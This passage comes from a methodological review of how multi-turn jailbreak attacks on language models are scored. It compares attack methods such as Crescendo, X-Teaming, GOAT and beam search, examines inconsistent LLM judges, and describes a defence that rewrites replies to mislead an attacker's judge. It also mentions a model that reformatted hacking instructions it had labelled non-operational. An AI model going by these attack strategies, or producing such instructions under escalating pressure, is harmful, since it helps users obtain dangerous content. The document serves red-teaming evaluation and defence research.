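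Under the first judge, beam search leads greedy selection by 12 conversations to 10, but this lead may be chance. In separate tests, the greedy attacker's success rate was 55% with two turns and 50% with three. An extra turn can't undo a concern the search has already found, so the drop must be variation between runs, and it is half the size of beam search's lead.

The methods may also have made different numbers of target calls. The project describes its budgets as fixed but gives no call counts. With four candidates per turn, the greedy attacker makes 12 calls over three turns. If beam search tried four candidates from each branch it kept, it made 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 calls. The totals match only if beam search split four candidates per turn between its branches. The adaptive attacker matched beam search's result without keeping several branches, which suggests that better user turns could replace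 the extra branches.

The reversal under the second judge is no more reliable than the original lead. The student rescored 52 replies that the rules had flagged, and the second judge confirmed five. The published rates and totals imply that it confirmed one of 8 replies from the greedy attacker, one of 17 from beam search and three of 16 from the adaptive attacker. If it had rejected the greedy attacker's one confirmed reply, beam search would have ranked above the greedy attacker.

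The finding about the rules themselves is better supported. The student labelled 40 replies by hand, and the rules gave 8 of them the same score as the student and the other 32 a higher score. In many of these 32 cases, the target had refused to replace a therapist and encouraged the user to seek other support, but the rules did not detect this. If only one flag in five is correct, about two of the 12 conversations flagged from beam search and two of the 10 from greedy selection contain real concerns.

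On 28 replies with labels from all three sources, the rules agreed with the student's labels 29% of the time, and the second judge agreed with them 75% of the time. The second judge missed some replies that the student considered mild concerns. It was a Mistral model, like the target, so its criteria for a good reply may have overlapped with the target's.

The poor judge was still somewhat useful for exploration. The adaptive attacker learned from it to ask for details about overdoses, and all of the attacker's three confirmed replies came from such requests. Neither judge scored any reply in the comparison as a serious failure.

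### Judges that contradict themselves and each other

*SEMA-Auto* tests whether judges repeat their own verdicts. Crescendo and X-Teaming use GPT-4o to decide when an attack has succeeded. *SEMA-Auto* sent replies that had ended an attack back to the same judge with the same instructions. Crescendo's judge repeated its verdict on 82.8% of the replies, and X-Teaming's on 92.0%.

Many of the reversals were extreme. Crescendo's judge counts a reply as a success if it scores at least 80 out of 100. When the judge's second verdict differed from its first, the new score was 0 in 71% of cases. So about 12% of the apparent successes scored at least 80 the first time and 0 the second.

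These percentages cover only replies the judge had already accepted. Lucky high scores are most common among those replies, so the judge may be more consistent on others. The second verdict can also be the wrong one. Still, an attack that stops at the first acceptance will record these lucky scores as successes.

Different judges disagree even more. The table shows success rates for the two attacks against GPT-4o on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

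| Final judge | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Guard | 88.8% | 78.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 44.2% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.3% | 47.7% |

Crescendo does better under one judge and worse under the other two. Some of the disagreement arises because the judges measure different things. Qwen3 Guard classifies a reply as safe, controversial or unsafe, while the other two assess whether it fulfils the original request, and a reply can be unsafe without fulfilling that request.

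An attack also tends to score higher when the judge that evaluates it resembles the one that guided it. Two trained attacks, TROJail and TRACE (unrelated to the defence of the same name), stop when the HarmBench classifier's confidence in success reaches 90%. The GPT-4o-mini judge counted only 51.6% of the TROJail conversations and 61.6% of the TRACE conversations that ended this way as successful.

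Agreement between judges doesn't prove harm either, because they can all make the same mistake about what counts as instructions. In one published example, GPT-5.4 answers a request for hacking instructions with a list that it calls non-operational, then reformats the list on the next turn. All three judges count the final reply as a success. The example includes only the beginning and end of that reply, so readers can't check whether the details were usable.

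### Disturbing the score on purpose

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses errors in the attacker's judge as a defence. It rewrites each reply before the attacker receives it, keeping the meaning but changing how harmful the reply looks to the judge. A separate check rejects rewrites that change the meaning.

Gong and colleagues' training taught the rewriter to make replies look worse than they are. They collected pairs of replies with the same meaning but different scores from a safety classifier, and first trained the rewriter on these pairs. A second round of training favoured versions that the classifier rated more likely to be unsafe.

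A judge that overrates harmless replies misleads attacks that wait for a higher score before moving on. The attacker treats an overrated early reply as progress and builds on it. The false score also becomes the one to beat, so the attacker may reject a later reply that shows real progress. If the judge gives a harmless reply the highest possible score, the attack stops without having achieved anything.

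Gong and colleagues tested the idea on X-Teaming's attacks against GPT-4o. Rewriting only the first reply substantially reduced the success rate. In another test, they left the scores unchanged but made the attacker move on from some turns that had not improved its score, instead of revising them as it normally would. The success rate fell as the number of these turns increased. The attack therefore depends on feedback throughout the conversation.

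These experiments show how false feedback affects an attack that revises its turns, but they don't test a beam search that ranks branches, where the effect could be quite different. If the rewriter added 20 points to every reply's score, the ranking at each turn would stay the same, and the search would keep the same branches. The ranking would change only if some replies gained more points than others.

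In Jao and Lampinen's experiment, selecting branches at random gave an average peak score 0.06 to 0.10 lower than selecting them with the Value Probes, but still well above Petri's. This gives an idea of how much a beam loses when its ranking contains no information. A score that favoured bad branches could do worse than random selection. A defence like D-Judge might produce such a score, but it could not affect a Value Probe, which reads the target's activations instead of the rewritten text.

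The rewriting results also matter for tests without such a defence. A target's wording varies naturally from reply to reply, so a search that tries many replies may select the ones whose wording sounds most harmful to the judge.

### What counts as a success

Even an accurate judge can produce a misleading result if the definition of success doesn't fit the question. Suppose a tester makes three four-turn attempts at one task, and a score of 7 or more out of 10 counts as a successful attack.

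| Attempt | Scores | Peak score | Success at the final turn? | Success at any turn? | First failure by the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 8, 1 | 8 | No | Yes | Turn 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | No | No | None |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 9 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Turn 4 |

The overall peak score is 9. The success rate is one in three if only the final turn counts, and two in three if any turn counts. ASR@3 counts the task as a success under either definition because at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

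Whether success is counted only at the final turn or at any turn can change which method ranks higher. In the tests in *SEMA-Auto*, GOAT always continued for ten turns, while X-Teaming stopped when its judge reported a success. Averaged over five targets on HarmBench, X-Teaming had the higher success rate at the final turn (52.2%, against 17.6% for GOAT), but GOAT had a slightly higher rate when success at any turn counted (63.0%, against 60.1% for X-Teaming).

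The argument for scoring only the final turn is that counting every turn gives one attack many chances to succeed. The fair comparison for the any-turn success rate of a ten-turn attack is therefore ASR@10 for a single-turn attack. If the any-turn rate is lower, the conversation has added nothing.

Final-turn scoring also penalises attacks that don't check whether they have already succeeded. SEMA, which writes seven turns in advance, failed at the final turn in 11% to 31% of the conversations where it succeeded at some turn, across two sets of requests and two judges. For Foot-in-the-Door, which also continues without a judge, the range was 27% to 38%.

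The argument for counting success at any turn is that the user still has the dangerous instructions even if the model later refuses. *SEMA-Auto* accepts this argument and reports any-turn success separately.

Any-turn success therefore seems the better definition for testing the target's safety. But a later turn can undo some kinds of harm. If the target makes a false claim and corrects it in its next reply, counting only the false claim overstates the problem.

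Neither definition fits a beam search exactly. With four branches and two candidates each, the last turn contains eight replies, and the worst reply may have come several turns earlier. The tester can end the returned conversation at its worst reply, so that it becomes the final turn. But the search made up to 96 attempts to find that reply, so comparing its result with that of a single conversation isn't fair.

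### What each measure can hide

The number of turns before the first failure can also mislead if it is averaged over successful attempts only. In the example above, the average is 3.5 turns, although the second attempt reached the turn limit without succeeding. An attack that works only on easy tasks can therefore look fast. Reporting the share of conversations in which the model has failed by each turn is better because it includes unsuccessful attempts.

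Turn counts can also omit turns removed by rollback. Chain of Attack reports 2.7 turns per conversation on AdvBench, a figure that excludes the turns it deleted and replaced before the final transcript. In a beam search, the turn number measures the length of the conversation, not the number of target calls. With eight target calls per turn, a failure at turn 3 takes between 17 and 24 calls to find.

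| Measure | Question it answers | What can change it without a change in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Peak score | How severe was the worst reply found? | More replies or a less consistent judge |
| Final-turn success | Did the conversation end in a successful attack? | An attacker that knows when to stop |
| Any-turn success | Did the target fail at any point? | Longer conversations |
| ASR@n | Did at least one of n attempts succeed? | More attempts |
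| Turns to first failure | How early did the target fail? | Deleted turns or missing unsuccessful attempts |

A report can give several of these measures if it also states the number of target calls and the definition of a successful attempt. With ten-turn conversations, the judge checks 50 replies for a failure when ASR@5 uses any-turn scoring, but only five when it uses final-turn scoring.

### Checklists and partial success

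A definition of success also needs a threshold for how harmful a reply must be. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports two success rates for the same attacks, both of which depend on a checklist with three main requirements. The harmful answer must be complete and structured, contain real values instead of placeholders, and include specific details that someone could follow.

A reply that meets any one of the three requirements scores at least 7 out of 10, which counts as a success under the lenient rate. The strict rate requires all three. The attack's earlier stages have their own checklists, but those only measure the attacker's progress, so the tester doesn't count a promising conversation as a harmful one.

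Shen and colleagues tested six models on seven harmful goals each, or 42 attacks per run, and repeated the run three times with the same settings.

| Run | Lenient success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 of 42 (100%) | 28 of 42 (66.7%) |
| B | 41 of 42 (97.6%) | 29 of 42 (69.0%) |
| C | 41 of 42 (97.6%) | 33 of 42 (78.6%) |

In the first run, a third of the attacks counted as successful only under the lenient definition. The success rate under the strict definition also varied by 12 percentage points between identical runs, so with this many goals, a small difference between two attack methods would be weak evidence that one is better.

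A panel of three language models fills in the checklist. One grades the reply, another challenges the grade, and a third defends it. They debate for two rounds and decide each item by majority vote. Shen and colleagues chose models from different families to reduce shared biases, but did not test whether this worked.

Before the main experiment, the researchers compared the panel with human labels on 34 replies. The panel caught 19 of the 20 harmful replies but also flagged 5 of the 14 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 36%. Fourteen replies are too few for a precise estimate, and they may have been unusually difficult to judge. The final stage of the attack allows three turns. If the same rate applied in the main experiment and errors were independent, three harmless replies would have a 74% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

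The checklist makes the definition clearer but can't correct a panel that misreads the reply. The three checks overlap and the same panel makes them, so they are more likely to all be wrong together than independent checks would be. A panel that mistakes invented details for real ones may also decide that the answer is complete and usable.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge the further problem that the panel also guides the attack. Its scores affect which techniques the attacker drops and when it moves to the next stage, so the attacker can learn what the panel tends to overrate. One of the six targets, Gemma 3 12B, is also the panel's grader, which makes its result as a target harder to trust.

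### A worst case is not a rate of harm

Suppose a search finds a conversation in which the target almost always gives a harmful reply. The result shows that the failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter it. That rate is

$$\text{rate of harm} = \sum_c P(c)\,F(c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is how often ordinary use produces the conversation $c$, and $F(c)$ is the chance that the target's next reply is harmful. A red-teaming search looks for conversations with high $F(c)$, regardless of $P(c)$.

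The search would report a conversation that leads to harm 80% of the time, even if it arises only once in ten million uses and so adds very little to the overall rate of harm. It might miss a kind of conversation that makes up 10% of use and goes wrong 1% of the time, although that kind adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, or one harmful reply in every thousand conversations.

A rare conversation can still matter more than a common one, because someone who wants the harmful reply can write the necessary turns deliberately. Its rarity in ordinary use then offers no protection. A tester concerned about deliberate misuse therefore has good reason to look for the worst case. For accidental harm, how often the conversation occurs matters too.

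Peak scores are especially easy to misread as rates. An average peak of 0.8 means that the worst reply in each audit scored 0.8 on average, not that 80% of conversations fail or that any of them would fail 80% of the time. The true worst case may score higher, because every search leaves most of the tree unexplored.

To estimate a rate, the tester needs a sample of ordinary conversations that no search has selected for severity. The judge's errors still matter. If the judge flags a share $q$ of the sample, wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless conversations and correctly flags a share $s$ of harmful ones, the estimated rate is

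$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

If the judge flags 2% of conversations as successful attacks ($q$), with a false positive rate of 1% ($f$) and a sensitivity of 95% ($s$), the corrected estimate of the success rate is about 1.1%, and nearly half the flags are false alarms. The correction works only if the error rates were measured on similar conversations. Rates measured on obvious examples may not apply to difficult ones.

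### Checking what the search finds

The most useful safeguard is a final judge that plays no part in the search, because the search then can't improve its result just by exploiting the mistakes of the judge that ranks its branches. In the forecasting condition of Jao and Lampinen's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the branches and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the results. But both models come from the same company and may make some of the same mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the user turns, so it was grading conversations it had helped write.

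A separate judge doesn't solve the selection problem if it scores all 96 replies and the tester reports the highest score, because a 1% false-alarm rate still gives a 62% chance of at least one false alarm. If the search judge instead picks one reply and the final judge scores only that one, the chance falls to 1%, provided the two judges make independent errors. However, this may miss a serious failure that the search judge underrated. Sending the final judge four replies is a reasonable compromise, with a 4% chance of at least one false alarm.

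Calling the same judge again can reduce random errors. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, a harmless audit produces about one false alarm on average. The tester could rescore each flagged reply twice and keep the flag only if the judge repeats it at least once. This takes about two extra calls per audit and reduces the chance of a false alarm from 62% to about 2%. Rescoring does not reduce systematic errors, because the judge will repeat them.

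Human reviewers can catch some of the judge's errors, particularly if they don't know which method produced a reply or what score it received. They should also read some unflagged replies, because they can't find what the judge missed by checking only the flagged ones. If reviewers confirm 30 out of 30 randomly chosen flags, the true share of false alarms is probably below 10%, but a large set of results could still contain several.

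Replaying a conversation tests whether the target's failure was due to chance. The simplest way is to resend the transcript through the last user turn and collect new replies. If 3 of 20 new replies are harmful, the estimated failure rate at that point is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. The estimate should exclude the original reply, because the search selected it for being severe.

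The tester can also replay the user turns from the beginning. This measures how often the whole sequence works, but the target's earlier replies may change, so the later user turns may no longer make sense. An attacker that adapts to the new replies avoids that problem, but the replay then tests the attacker's approach instead of the original conversation.

Judges should also receive as little information about the test as possible. A search file may contain the attacker's plan, the method's name, earlier scores or a note that the conversation was the worst one found. Any of these could lead the judge to expect a failure. The judge needs a definition of the behaviour and enough of the conversation to understand the reply, including the target's standing instructions if they affect what it should have done.

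Removing too much from the judge's input can create new errors. The HarmBench classifier reads only the original harmful request and the reply, so the attacker's wording can't influence it directly. But it also can't recognise harm that depends on earlier turns, such as encouraging a user who has already described a delusion. Testers can check whether the earlier turns matter by scoring the same conversations with and without them, changing nothing else. If the scores differ, human reviewers can check which scores are more accurate.
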